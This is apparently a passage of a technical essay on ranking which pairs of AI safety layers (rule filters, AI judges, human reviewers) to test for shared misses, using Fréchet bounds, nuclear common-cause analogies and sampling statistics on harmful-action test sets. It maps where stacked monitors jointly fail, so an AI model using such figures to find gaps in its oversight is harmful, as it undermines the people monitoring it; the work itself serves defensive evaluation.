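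The formula with t has a practical advantage when the solo miss rates are far apart, which is when Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing unadjusted φ between pairs. In the lenient counts, for example, a φ of 0.4 between GPT-5.5 and Haiku would require them to miss about nine of the same actions, but GPT-5.5 missed only eight in total. The formula with t can't produce such a result, because its joint miss rate never exceeds the smaller solo miss rate. With the values from the snippets, it predicts a 60% reduction for the rules and GPT-5.5 and 29% for GPT-5.5 with either Haiku or Opus. The observed reductions were 75% and 25%, so the pair with the larger predicted reduction was again the better one.

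### Ranges and beliefs

An operator could avoid choosing a single value by reporting the full range of reductions for each pair, as Ferson and Tucker did. In the five-layer stack, this range is correct but can't rank the pairs, because it is 0% to 100% for all ten. Any two layers might never miss the same action, which would reduce the risk to zero, or their misses might overlap completely, which would leave the interval unchanged.

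Narrower ranges for φ can rule out some pairs as the first to measure. Suppose the operator believes that φ is between 0 and 0.2 for the rules with a judge and between 0.3 and 0.6 for two judges. Measuring the dependence between the rules and GPT-5.5 would then narrow the interval by 65% to 86%, compared with 63% to 85% for the rules and Opus, and 32% to 61% for GPT-5.5 and Opus, the best pair of judges. Either of the first two pairs is therefore a better choice than any pair of judges, whatever the true values within these ranges. Neither the ranges nor a difference of 1 percentage point between the predictions for those two pairs is enough to determine which of them is better.

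The reliability of this result depends on the upper limit of 0.2 for the rules. On the code snippets, which the rules mostly failed to recognize, the overlap corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If the operator raised the limit to 0.4, the reduction for the rules and Opus could be as low as 41%, and its range would overlap with the range for GPT-5.5 and Opus.

It can be easier to calculate the φ at which two pairs swap ranks than to guess φ. If GPT-5.5 and Opus have a φ of 0.4, the rules and Opus remain the better choice unless that pair's φ is above 0.30. The operator then only has to judge whether that much overlap is likely, which depends largely on whether the rules were written for the kind of harm in question.

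This calculation is especially useful for pairs that include a human reviewer, for which nobody has published a φ. In the earlier stack of a rule filter, an AI judge and a human reviewer, the judge and the reviewer ranked first under the assumption of independence, with a 90% reduction, and the filter and the reviewer ranked second, with 80%. If the filter and the reviewer are independent, a φ of only 0.08 between the judge and the reviewer is enough to reverse that order. Few people would be confident that φ is below 0.08, especially if the reviewer sees the judge's verdict. The operator should treat the two pairs as roughly equal and choose between them by the cost of each test.

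The last option is to assign probabilities to several values of φ and average the reduction over them. For instance, the operator might consider φ between two judges equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. For five of the six pairs of judges, the average is exactly the reduction at 0.4, because the reduction falls in a straight line as φ rises and the gain at 0.2 offsets the loss at 0.6. For Haiku and Sonnet, the average is 22%, slightly higher than the 19% at 0.4. At a φ of 0.6, their joint miss rate would exceed GPT-5.5's solo miss rate, so measuring them would not narrow the interval, and the reduction stops at 0% instead of following the line below zero.

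Averaging is more useful when the operator can imagine two very different situations. Suppose the rules are equally likely to be well suited to the harm, with a φ of 0, or poorly suited to it, with a φ of 0.3. The average reduction is then 70% when the rules are paired with GPT-5.5, 68% with Opus, 63% with Haiku, and 52% with Sonnet. All four pairs still rank above GPT-5.5 and Opus, at 51%, though the rules and Sonnet barely do.

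Ferson and Siegrist object to spreading probability evenly over values that nobody knows, and someone who shares their view might object to this average too. But the operator needs the belief only to choose a measurement and can leave it out of the risk interval, which should still include every joint miss rate that the evidence allows. A poor belief may then lead the operator to waste a test, but it can't make the system look safer than it is.

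### How nuclear engineers choose

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long faced a similar problem. Plants have spare pumps, valves and generators, but a shared weakness can disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. These failures are too rare at most plants for analysts to measure a plant's own rates, so they start with assumed values.

Nuclear risk analysts first decide which components could plausibly fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these common cause component groups, and its plant models usually limit each group to components that can replace each other within one system. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that the American standard for risk assessment requires analysts to consider shared operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer,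 and maintenance. But analysts have no guidance on how to weigh these factors, and the groups in existing models partly reflect the experience of whoever built them.

The NRC proposes that analysts put two interchangeable components in one group if they use the same failure data for both. A different manufacturer isn't enough to separate them, since it doesn't necessarily mean a different design. AI judges from different companies are a close parallel, and on the evidence so far they also belong in one group.

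Analysts generally leave components out of the group if they differ enough to need separate failure data. One plant has two emergency diesel generators and a third generator of a different type for blackouts. Under the proposed rule, the model includes a common-cause failure of the first two but not of all three. The NRC admits that this can understate the risk, because the three generators probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. It advises analysts to examine this uncertainty when it could affect a decision.

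Different machines can also contain the same vulnerable part. In 1998, pump packing, which forms a seal, failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one plant. The NRC nevertheless recommends against adding a separate term for such failures to the model, because the data are so limited that the term's uncertainty would outweigh its benefit.

Assuming a φ of 0 between a rule filter and an AI judge is the same kind of simplification as assuming independence in a plant model. If the assumption is wrong in a plant model, the calculated risk is too low, and the error may go unnoticed. In a pinching study, the same error moves the pair up the ranking, so the operator is likely to measure the pair and discover the mistake. But if the operator wrongly expects a pair to overlap heavily, the pair drops to the bottom of the list, and nobody may ever measure it.

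Analysts estimate how often a failure affects more than one component in a group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, the alpha factor. For a group of two pumps, it is the share of failure events that disable both, so if 3 out of 100 events disabled both pumps, the alpha factor is 3%. Analysts start with a generic estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment and adjust it as they collect data on the particular component.

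Ma and colleagues found large differences between the generic estimate and separate starting estimates for each kind of component. The estimates for pumps and generators were about 40% to 70% lower than the generic one. Those for valves were 20% to 100% higher, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, were two to three times as high. The differences usually shrank once analysts added the data for particular components. Ma and colleagues report agreement that the separate estimates should replace the generic one.

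A generic φ for safeguards would have the same flaw. The average over Yang's ten pairs, about 0.28, is too high for every pair that includes the rules and too low for every pair of judges.

The nuclear experience also suggests a limit to how finely an operator should divide the pairs. Ma and colleagues describe another set of estimates that separates failures by cause, such as design, environment or human error, and these can differ widely from the generic values. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, for example, the alpha factor is about 1.1% overall but 3.5% for environmental causes. Yet Ma and colleagues consider these estimates more uncertain than those by kind of component, because each one combines data from dissimilar equipment and the recorded causes often don't match the problem under review. The data on safeguards are even more limited. They support using one φ for a pair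 of AI judges and another for a judge paired with a rule filter, but not yet a separate φ for every combination of company, model size and training method.

Nuclear analysts may have to rely on assumed values for a long time. The NRC's database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to update as failures become rarer. An operator of AI safeguards can replace the assumed value with a measured one by running two layers on the same set of harmful test cases, without waiting for accidents.

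## Why the best first measurement may not lead to the best second one

A pinching study ranks pairs by how much measuring each one alone would narrow the risk interval. The first result changes how much measuring each remaining pair would narrow it, so an operator who tests the top two pairs on the list may find the second test useless.

### Why the percentages don't add up

Ferson and Tucker give an example that multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 2, so the product is between 0 and 8. Fixing any one quantity at its midpoint, 1, halves the range to 0–4, so each quantity has an importance of 50% and the three importances sum to 150%. With ten such quantities, the sum would be 500%.

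If an analyst fixes the three quantities one after another, the range shrinks from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to a single value. Fixing the second quantity alone would remove 50% of the original range, but fixing it after the first removes only 25%.

Ferson and Tucker were answering an analyst named Andres, who had argued that a model can have at most ten influential inputs if each must contribute at least 10% of the uncertainty. That follows if uncertainty means variance, which analysts can divide into shares that sum to 100%. Ferson and Tucker call the belief that other measures of uncertainty divide the same way the "anova myth", after analysis of variance. Andres had compared inputs to members of the Canadian House of Commons, only a few of whom can be influential. Ferson and Tucker compare them instead to US senators, any one of the hundred of whom can hold up a bill by filibuster. They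 agree that a few inputs usually dominate in practice, but they don't think this must always be so.

As with senators, measuring one pair of safeguard layers can make measuring another redundant. If harm gets through only when every layer misses it, one pair that rarely misses the same cases keeps the risk low, whatever the other pairs do. In the earlier stack of a rule filter, an AI judge and a human reviewer, the reductions under independence for the three pairs were 60%, 80% and 90%. These sum to 230%, so they can't be added together to get the total reduction. If the judge and the reviewer are independent, the risk is at most 0.5%. Learning that the filter and the judge are also independent, with a joint miss rate of 2%, doesn't lower that limit.

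The same thing happens in Yang's stack of a rule layer and four AI judges, where the four pairs that include the rules ranked highest on the observed counts. Measuring the top pair, the rules and Opus, narrows the interval from 0–55 actions to 0–7. The rules and GPT-5.5 ranked second, but they both missed the same 10 actions, so measuring them can't lower an upper end that is already 7. The lower end stays at 0 because a judge outside the measured pairs might catch all seven. None of the other nine pairs would narrow the interval further, so an operator who measured the top four would waste three tests.

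### Three judges and two tests

A second test can also be worth far more than its place in the ranking suggests. For example, a stack could use only three of Yang's judges. Tested alone, GPT-5.5 missed 55 actions, Opus missed 61, and Sonnet missed 107. A harmful action gets through the stack only if all three miss it, so the solo tests put the number that get through between 0 and 55.

| Pairs measured | Actions that get past all three | Reduction in width |
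|---|---|---|
| None | 0–55 | – |
| GPT-5.5 with Opus | 0–27 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 with Sonnet | 0–32 | 42% |
| Opus with Sonnet | 0–53 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 with Opus, and GPT-5.5 with Sonnet | 4–27 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 with Opus, and Opus with Sonnet | 19–27 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with Sonnet, and Opus with Sonnet | 0–32 | 42% |
| All three pairs | 19–27 | 85% |

The best single measurement removes 51% of the width and the second best removes 42%, but together they remove only 58%. Combining the best with the worst, which removes 4% by itself, removes 85%.

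Opus and Sonnet both missed 53 actions. This hardly lowers the upper end, since GPT-5.5 already keeps it at 55. But it also means that Sonnet caught only 61 − 53 = 8 of the actions that Opus missed. GPT-5.5 and Opus both missed 27 actions, and Sonnet can have caught at most 8 of those. At least 19 therefore got past all three:

27 + 53 − 61 = 19

The figure of 53 has no such effect on its own, because GPT-5.5 might have caught everything that Opus and Sonnet both missed. It becomes useful once the operator knows how many of Opus's misses GPT-5.5 shares. A strong dependence that barely lowers the upper end of the interval can then raise the lower end a lot. Yang found that the three-judge stacks containing GPT-5.5 let through between 19 and 25 actions, within the calculated interval of 19 to 27.

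The same argument works for any three layers A, B and C if the operator has measured A with B and B with C:

max(0, p_AB + p_BC − p_B) ≤ p_ABC ≤ min(p_AB, p_BC)

These are the Fréchet bounds again, applied to the cases that B misses instead of to all harmful cases. The remaining width, the upper bound minus the lower, is the smallest of p_AB, p_BC, p_B − p_AB and p_B − p_BC. When Opus is the shared layer, these are 27, 53, 34 and 8 actions, so the width is 8. When GPT-5.5 is shared, they are 27, 32, 28 and 23, so the width is 23.

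By this rule, the interval becomes narrow if either A or C misses nearly all of what B misses, or hardly any of it. A result in the middle helps least. Suppose the operator has measured GPT-5.5 with Opus and is about to measure Opus with Sonnet. A joint count below 27 would lower the upper end of the interval, and a count above 34 would raise the lower end. A count from 27 to 34 (a φ of about 0.22 to 0.33) would leave the interval at 0–27.

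To choose the second measurement, the operator has to try intermediate assumed values as well as the two Fréchet bounds. Checking only the bounds is enough for the first measurement when every layer must fail, but it is badly misleading for the second. If Opus and Sonnet shared no misses, nothing would get past all three judges. If Sonnet missed everything that Opus missed, exactly 27 actions would. The interval would shrink to a single number in both cases, but a result between these extremes might not shrink it at all.

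### Measure, insert the result and rank again

The remedy is to treat a ranking as advice about the next test only:

1. Calculate the risk interval from everything known so far.
2. Choose an assumed value, or several, for each unmeasured pair. Calculate how far each would narrow the interval, and rank the pairs.
3. If the stack is small, do the same for every combination of two measurements.
4. Measure the pair that comes first, or the first pair of the best combination.
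5. Add the measured joint miss rate to the linear program as a new equation. The result is the new baseline.
6. Revise the assumed values for the remaining pairs and return to step 2.

Step 3 takes little computing. A stack of five layers has 45 combinations of two pairs, a stack of ten has 990, and each combination needs two linear programs.

Step 6 matters because a result can rule out values that seemed reasonable before. After measuring GPT-5.5 with Opus and Opus with Sonnet, the operator knows that at least 19 actions got past all three judges, so GPT-5.5 and Sonnet must share at least 19 misses. If they were independent, they would share only about 10 or 11, so the linear program has no solution if the operator still pinches them to independence.

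Following these steps doesn't guarantee the fewest tests. Suppose the operator assumes a φ of 0.4 for every pair of judges, which is reasonable given the published evidence. GPT-5.5 with Opus ranks first, and measuring it gives 27 joint misses. In the next round, the assumed φ implies about 37 joint misses for GPT-5.5 with Sonnet, which would narrow the interval from 0–27 to about 9–27, and about 39 for Opus with Sonnet, which would narrow it only to about 5–27. The operator therefore measures GPT-5.5 with Sonnet and finds 32 joint misses, which narrows the interval only to 4–27. The operator then needs a third test, of Opus with Sonnet, to narrow it to 19–27.

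Comparing combinations of two measurements would not have prevented the extra test. If φ is 0.4 throughout, the two pairs that include GPT-5.5 have a predicted reduction of 67%, compared with 60% for the combination that was actually best. The order changes only if the operator expects a φ above about 0.45 between Opus and Sonnet, where Yang observed 0.60. Both judges come from Anthropic, but that alone gave the operator little reason to expect such a high value, so the extra test was mostly bad luck.

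A high expected φ moves Opus and Sonnet down the ranking before the first measurement, but a high enough φ moves them up afterward. An operator who ruled out every pair with a small predicted reduction in the first round would have missed this change.

#### Tests that are not pairs

If the operator still has the cases from the first test, the best second test may be to run all the other layers on only the cases that both measured layers missed, instead of measuring another pair. In Yang's five-layer stack, the rules and Opus both missed 7 actions. Running the remaining three judges on those 7 would have shown that 2 get past all five layers, which would have removed all the remaining width. This approach is especially useful when a layer is a human reviewer, who would read 7 actions instead of 560.

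The calculations with separate pairs are for when this isn't possible. For example, one company may have tested GPT-5.5 with Opus, and another may have tested Opus with Sonnet on a different sample of the same kinds of cases. Neither company would have all three models' verdicts on the same action.

Existing records may also help before the operator pays for another test. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds from known separate distributions and records with missing entries, without assuming anything about why the entries are missing. One example is a split questionnaire, in which each person answers only some of the questions. Such records can narrow the bounds considerably even if they never show the outcomes together. The paper leaves accounting for sampling error to future research.

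Partial information about safeguards can help. Suppose layer A misses only harmful emails and layer B misses only harmful uploads. They can't both miss the same case, and the operator can learn this by sorting the results of each layer's solo test by type of case, without running both layers on the same case.

#### When to stop

Some uncertainty may remain after every available test. In *Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets* (2026), an experimenter pays to sample several quantities and can use earlier samples to choose later ones, but can never observe one part of the system. Even if the experimenter knew everything else exactly, they could only narrow the result to an interval, whose width depends on how freely the unobserved part can vary.

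Pairwise tests have a similar limit. For the three judges, measuring all three pairwise joint miss counts narrows the interval to 19–27, but two of the counts are enough to do this. A third pairwise test would not narrow it further, although directly counting the actions that all three judges missed would reduce the width from 8 actions to zero. An operator can estimate this limit in advance by assuming values for all the remaining pairs at once. If the interval would still be too wide for the decision, the operator should look for a different kind of test instead of measuring those pairs.

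### Choosing several tests in advance

Sometimes an operator must commit to several tests before seeing any results, for example because the reviewers are available for only one week. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) studies this problem for experiments on cause and effect. It defines the "potency" of a set of experiments as the reduction in width that the set guarantees, whatever the results.

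In one of their examples, researchers want the probability that a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome, meaning that a person would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. Existing data put this probability between 0 and 0.6. One experiment would measure how common the outcome is when everyone receives the treatment, and another would measure it when nobody does. Either experiment alone is guaranteed to narrow the range to a width of at most 0.5, and the two together are guaranteed to narrow it to at most 0.4.

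For safeguards, the difference between one test and two can be greater. Testing one pair of the three judges doesn't guarantee a narrower interval, because the two judges' misses might overlap completely and leave it at 0–55. But any two pairs share a judge, and after both are tested, the remaining width can't exceed half of that judge's misses. Testing the two pairs that include GPT-5.5 therefore guarantees a width of at most 27 actions, a 51% reduction. The guaranteed reduction is 45% for the two pairs that include Opus and only 4% for the two that include Sonnet.

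An operator who chose by this guarantee would pick the two pairs that include GPT-5.5. On the observed counts, those pairs give a 58% reduction, compared with 85% for the pairs that share Opus. Choosing by the guarantee protects the operator from the worst possible result but ignores which results are likely. It is most useful when the operator has no credible value for φ, as with a judge and a human reviewer.

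Maringgele and Etesami prove that finding the most potent set within a budget is NP-hard. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Choosing the best remaining item each time can miss the best set, even when the values add up. Suppose one test takes six days and removes 5 percentage points of width, while two others take five days each and remove 4 points each. With ten days available, an operator who starts with the largest reduction, or the largest reduction per day, runs the first test and has no time for another, although the other two would together have removed 8 points.

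To make the search manageable, Maringgele and Etesami discard hopeless candidates before calculating any bounds. In random causal networks and 11 standard ones, their two rules removed 50% to 88% of the single experiments on average. When searching for sets of experiments, they discard only experiments whose results the existing data already determine, because an experiment that guarantees nothing alone may help in combination with another. Similarly, an operator can drop a pair of safeguards for good if its joint miss rate follows from what is already known, but a predicted reduction of 0% is only a reason to skip it for now.

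### When a greedy choice is good enough

Measuring the top-ranked pair and then ranking again is a greedy method, which takes the best available option at each step without looking further ahead.

Choosing tests one at a time works well when they concern separate parts of the risk. In the earlier example, the email and upload routes have separate checks that each miss 10% of cases. If the checks on each route fail independently, measuring either route's pair narrows the risk interval by 50%, and measuring both narrows it by 95%, from 0%–20% to 1%–2%. The two reductions nearly add up, so the order hardly matters, and an operator who can run only one test loses little by ignoring combinations.

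Greedy choices are also fairly safe when each test adds less after other tests than it would alone. A well-known optimization theorem guarantees that a greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible total reduction if this always holds and all tests use the same share of the budget. Pairs that rarely miss the same cases tend to behave this way. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair is independent, the first measurement narrows the interval from 0%–10% to 0%–1%, and the second doesn't narrow it further.

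This condition fails when the safeguards' misses overlap heavily. Suppose instead that every pair jointly misses 9% of cases. The first measurement narrows the interval only from 0%–10% to 0%–9%, a 10% reduction. The second narrows it to 8%–9%, for a total reduction of 90%. An operator who required each measurement to remove at least a fifth of the width would not make even the first one. This problem is most likely when a stack contains several AI judges, since their misses overlap heavily. In that case, the operator should calculate how much combinations of at least two measurements could narrow the interval before deciding that none is worthwhile.

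### A greedy search for the worst dependence

Engineers have used a greedy method on a related problem with many unknown dependences. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the dependences that make a computer model's result most alarming. It assumes that engineers know each input's distribution but not how the inputs depend on each other, and that they can run the model but not see inside it.

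The search starts with every pair of inputs independent. It makes one pair dependent and simulates the model many times at each of a range of strengths. After repeating this for every pair, it keeps the pair that produces the worst result. In the next round, it tries each remaining pair together with the pair already chosen, adjusting both strengths. It stops when no additional pair makes the result worse or when it reaches its computing limit. The method assumes that only a few pairs matter much.

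For p pairs, the first round has to try p candidates, the second p − 1, and so on. The total number of model runs is

runs = F × n × [N₀p + N₁(p − 1) + N₂(p − 2) + …]

where F is the number of mathematical families of dependence tried, n is the number of simulations for each setting, and N₀, N₁ and so on are the numbers of settings tried for each candidate in each round. In a test with ten inputs, and so 45 pairs, Benoumechiara and colleagues used 25 settings per pair in the first round and 300,000 simulations per setting, or about 340 million runs. The second round used 100 settings per pair and needed about 1.3 billion. This was practical only because the test model was a simple weighted sum. But trying just five strengths for every pair in every combination would take 5⁴⁵ settings, a number with 32 digits.

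The greedy search did much better in this test than a search that spread 6,000 settings across all 45 pairs at once. The broad search found nothing worse than independence, while the greedy search found a clearly worse case in its first round by making a single pair dependent. Later rounds added only small changes.

Benoumechiara and colleagues also applied the method to a real industrial component that must survive an accident without cracking. The model calculates the component's resistance divided by the stress on it, and the critical limit is 1. Its six uncertain inputs form 15 pairs. Engineers knew the dependence for two pairs and gave plausible ranges for the other 13.

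With those 13 pairs treated as independent, the ratio was above about 1.8 in 99% of simulated accidents, which suggests a comfortable margin. A broad search found dependences that lowered this figure to about 1.2. The greedy search lowered it to about 1.1 using only four of the 13 pairs. This is the lowest value found, but it hasn't been proven to be the minimum. The search covered only one family of dependence, so the true worst case might be below 1.

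#### When the worst case lies in the middle

Trying only the strongest possible positive and negative dependence for each pair could save much of this computing, and it is enough for many models. In a simplified model of a river overflowing a dike, the worst case occurred when two of the inputs were perfectly correlated.

Benoumechiara and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs. The first is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the second between −1 and 3, and the result is

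0.58x₁²x₂² − x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂

In one example, the dependence that made the lowest 5% of results as low as possible had a Kendall's τ of about 0.5. Kendall's τ is a correlation based on ranks that runs from −1 to 1. In a second example, with two investments that occasionally pay extremely well, the median result was most extreme at a τ of about 0.53, so testing only the two ends of the range would have missed both results.

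If a stack fails only when every layer fails, the worst case for the risk is simpler, because more overlap between two layers never lowers the upper end of the risk range. A similar trap remains with the width of that range after a second measurement. For the three judges, the width was largest when Opus and Sonnet overlapped moderately.

#### Why the worst case is not a measurement plan

The method of Benoumechiara and colleagues finds the dependences that could make a system most dangerous, whereas a pinching study identifies the measurements from which an operator would learn the most about the system.

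If the three judges are independent, about one action gets past all of them. Complete overlap between GPT-5.5 and Opus raises this to between 10 and 11, while complete overlap in either of the other pairs raises it only to 6. The search would therefore choose GPT-5.5 with Opus first, as the pinching study did. In the second round, the two remaining pairs tie, because complete overlap in either raises the number to 55. But on the observed counts, measuring Opus with Sonnet next leaves a range 8 actions wide, compared with 23 for GPT-5.5 with Sonnet.

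In a large stack, a search for the worst case can still narrow dozens of pairs to a shortlist of those that could cause serious trouble. To choose among them, the operator has to assume a plausible joint miss rate for each pair and calculate both ends of the interval, because measuring a pair that can't make the worst case worse may still show that the best case was too optimistic.

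## What a real measurement delivers compared with a pinch

A pinch sets a dependence to one exact value, while a real test only estimates it, because an operator can run only a limited number of harmful cases. The estimate also depends on which models and cases the operator used and on what counted as a miss. A real test may therefore narrow the risk interval less than a pinch to the same value, and it may show that a different pair should have been measured first.

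### Seven joint misses out of 560

In Yang's stack of a rule layer and four AI judges, the rules and Opus were the top-ranked pair on the strict counts, which treat an escalation to a human as a miss. Both missed the same 7 of the 560 harmful actions, or 1.25%. That count is exact for those 560 actions, but an operator wants to know how often both will miss new ones. Another 560 actions of the same kind might easily produce 4 joint misses or 11.

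The standard exact method puts the true joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, with 95% confidence. A test this size would find seven or fewer joint misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.6%, and seven or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.5%.

A joint miss rate of exactly 1.25% would narrow the baseline risk interval of 0%–9.8% by 87%. An operator who wants to guard against sampling error has to use 2.6% as the new upper end, which narrows the interval by 74% instead. The table gives the same calculation for three pairs.

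| Pair | Joint misses | 95% interval for the joint miss rate | Observed reduction | Reduction at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 0.5%–2.6% | 87% | 74%–95% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0.9%–3.3% | 82% | 67%–91% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 3.2%–6.9% | 51% | 29%–67% |

The ranges for the two pairs with the rules overlap almost completely, so 560 actions are too few to show which pair is better. They are enough to show that both pairs are probably better than GPT-5.5 and Opus.

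The 74% slightly understates the test's benefit, because it compares a cautious upper end with a baseline that ignores sampling error. The baseline's upper end is GPT-5.5's solo miss rate, which is also an estimate and could be as high as 12.6%. If the operator uses cautious figures for both, the upper end falls from 12.6% to 2.6%, a reduction of 80%.

Greater precision requires many more cases. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of joint misses, however many cases the operator tests. To know a joint miss rate to within about 20% of its value, an operator needs roughly 100 joint misses. At a rate of 1.25%, that takes 8,000 harmful cases.

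These intervals also leave out some of the error. They assume the 560 actions are a random sample of harmful actions, but people and language models wrote them as test cases. The judges aren't perfectly consistent either. When Yang gave Opus 100 of the actions a second time, one by one instead of in batches of ten, its decision on whether to block changed for 6 of them. When a joint miss rate is near 1%, a few changed verdicts can change the estimate a lot.

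### When a test finds no joint misses

A test that finds no joint misses doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

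The rules and Opus had no joint misses on the 129 harmful actions in one of Yang's three collections. By the rule of three, their joint miss rate on actions of that kind could still be as high as 2.3% (3/129). That is above the 1.25% observed across all three collections, so the zero doesn't establish that joint misses are rarer on actions of that kind.

The rule also explains why Srivastava gives a figure close to 3,000 harmful cases for showing that a rate is below 0.1%. If one joint miss turns up, the operator needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim, and about 6,300 if two do.

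Pinching can be especially misleading for good layers. Suppose the best layer misses 1% of harmful cases and the operator pairs it with one that misses 10%. Pinching to independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%, which implies that the interval will narrow by 90%. But even if a test on 560 cases finds no joint misses, the interval's upper end falls only from 1% to 0.53%, a reduction of 47%. The operator can calculate this limit before running the test.

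### Testing the second layer only on what the first missed

Evaluators can measure a pair of layers by running one on every case and the other only on the cases the first one missed. This takes fewer runs than running both layers on every case. On the same set of cases, both methods find exactly the same joint misses, so they estimate the joint miss rate equally precisely.

The rules missed 78 of the 560 actions in Yang's data. Running Opus on only those 78 would have been enough to find the 7 that Opus also missed. The operator would not learn Opus's solo miss rate this way, which they need to calculate φ or tell whether the layers are independent. That matters little if a solo test has already measured that rate.

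The saving is largest when the second layer is a person. If a reviewer takes three minutes per action, 560 actions take 28 hours and 78 take about four. The operator could instead use the full 28 hours to review the actions that the rules missed from a set of about 4,000 harmful ones. At a joint miss rate of 1.25%, this would find about 50 joint misses and narrow the 95% interval from 0.5%–2.6% to about 0.9%–1.6%. In either design, the reviewer should also see some harmless actions, because someone who knows that every action is harmful will object to all of them.

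The choice of design can change which pair gives the best value. Take the earlier stack of a rule filter, an AI judge and a human reviewer, which miss 20%, 10% and 5% of harmful cases respectively. Suppose the filter costs nothing to run and the reviewer costs $3 per case. In Yang's records, the three Anthropic judges used 26 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens for about 3,650 verdicts. At assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, that is a rough estimate of 4 to 5 cents per verdict, so the table uses 5 cents for the judge.

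The expected reductions assume that the filter is independent of the other two layers and that φ between the judge and the reviewer is 0.2. The costs are for 1,000 harmful cases and exclude the cost of writing the cases and reviewing harmless ones.

| Pair | Expected reduction | Cost if both see every case | Reduction per $100 | Cost if the second sees only misses | Reduction per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
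| Filter and judge | 60% | $50 | 120 points | $10 | 600 points |
| Filter and reviewer | 80% | $3,000 | 2.7 points | $600 | 13 points |
| Judge and reviewer | 64% | $3,050 | 2.1 points | $350 | 18 points |

The filter and the judge come first either way because they are so cheap to test. The figure of 600 points is only a ratio, since no test can remove more than 100% of the width, but it shows the operator has little reason to delay this test.

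The ranking of the two pairs that include the reviewer depends on which cases the reviewer reads. If the reviewer reads every case, both tests cost about the same, and the filter's pair is better because its expected reduction is larger. If the reviewer reads only the cases the other layer missed, that means 100 cases for the judge's pair and 200 for the filter's. The judge's pair then costs enough less to give more reduction per dollar.

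### When one test can cover every pair

This ranking is unnecessary for software layers that one operator controls, as in Yang's test. The operator can run every layer on the same cases, which measures all the pairs at once, along with every larger group.

Testing all three layers together can be affordable even when one of them is a human reviewer. In the example above, if the filter and the judge are independent, about 20 of 1,000 cases would get past both. The reviewer could read those 20 for $60, which would show the operator how many cases get past all three layers. Including $10 for the judge, the whole test costs $70, less than measuring either pair that includes the reviewer. An operator who can run this test should skip the pairwise ranking.

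Often a company can't test two safeguards together on its own. For example, it may deploy another company's AI model, with a classifier that the provider runs on its own servers. The deploying company may see only that a request failed, not which safeguard stopped it, and the provider may not want to run another company's test cases. A joint test then requires an agreement between the two companies, and it makes sense to negotiate first for the pair of safeguards that matters most.

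Layers may also act at different times. A filter checks an action before it runs, while an auditor may look through the logs a week later. To find out whether the auditor would catch what the filter missed, the operator has to let harmful actions run in a realistic test environment and wait for the audit. Human review raises a similar problem if reviewers need a case's history to judge it, because judging isolated actions would not test the same skill.

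Measuring rare failures requires producing and correctly labeling thousands of harmful cases, which is another reason to set priorities. For one of Yang's collections, an independent person relabeled all 224 candidate cases without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 31 of those labels. After further filtering, 189 cases remained, of which 87 were harmful. An operator who needs 3,000 harmful cases for each kind of harm probably can't build all those sets at once, so the first set should test the pair of safeguards whose dependence contributes most to the width of the risk interval.

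### What counts as a miss

The same verdicts produce a different ranking under Yang's lenient definition, which counts an escalation as a catch. GPT-5.5 then misses only 8 actions, so the baseline interval shrinks from 0–55 actions to 0–8.

| Pair | Strict joint misses | Reduction from 0–55 | Lenient joint misses | Reduction from 0–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 87% | 7 | 12.5% |
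| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 82% | 2 | 75% |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 75% | 9 | 0% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 75% | 10 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 51% | 6 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 44% | 6 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 42% | 5 | 37.5% |

The rules and Opus miss the same seven actions under both definitions. Measuring this pair removes 12.5% of the interval's width under the lenient definition, compared with 87% under the other, because GPT-5.5 alone already limits the lenient risk to 8 actions. For the same reason, measuring any other pair without GPT-5.5 would not narrow the lenient interval.

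The lenient percentages depend on very few actions. Each additional joint miss lowers a reduction by 12.5 percentage points, so one more would eliminate the reduction for the rules and Opus. For the rules and GPT-5.5, two joint misses out of 560 are consistent with a rate from 0.04% to 1.3%. At 1.3%, about 7 actions would get past both, and the reduction would be 10% instead of 75%.

A human reviewer will stop some escalated actions but not all, so neither definition is exactly right for a stack that includes one. If the reviewer lets through a share u of escalated actions, the rules and GPT-5.5 jointly miss about 2 + 8u actions, because 8 of their 10 strict joint misses involve an escalation. The rules and Opus jointly miss 7 whatever the value of u. The two pairs are equal when u is 62.5%, and below that the rules and GPT-5.5 are the better pair to measure. With a reviewer who lets through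 20%, measuring the rules and GPT-5.5 would narrow the interval by about 79%, compared with 60% for the rules and Opus.

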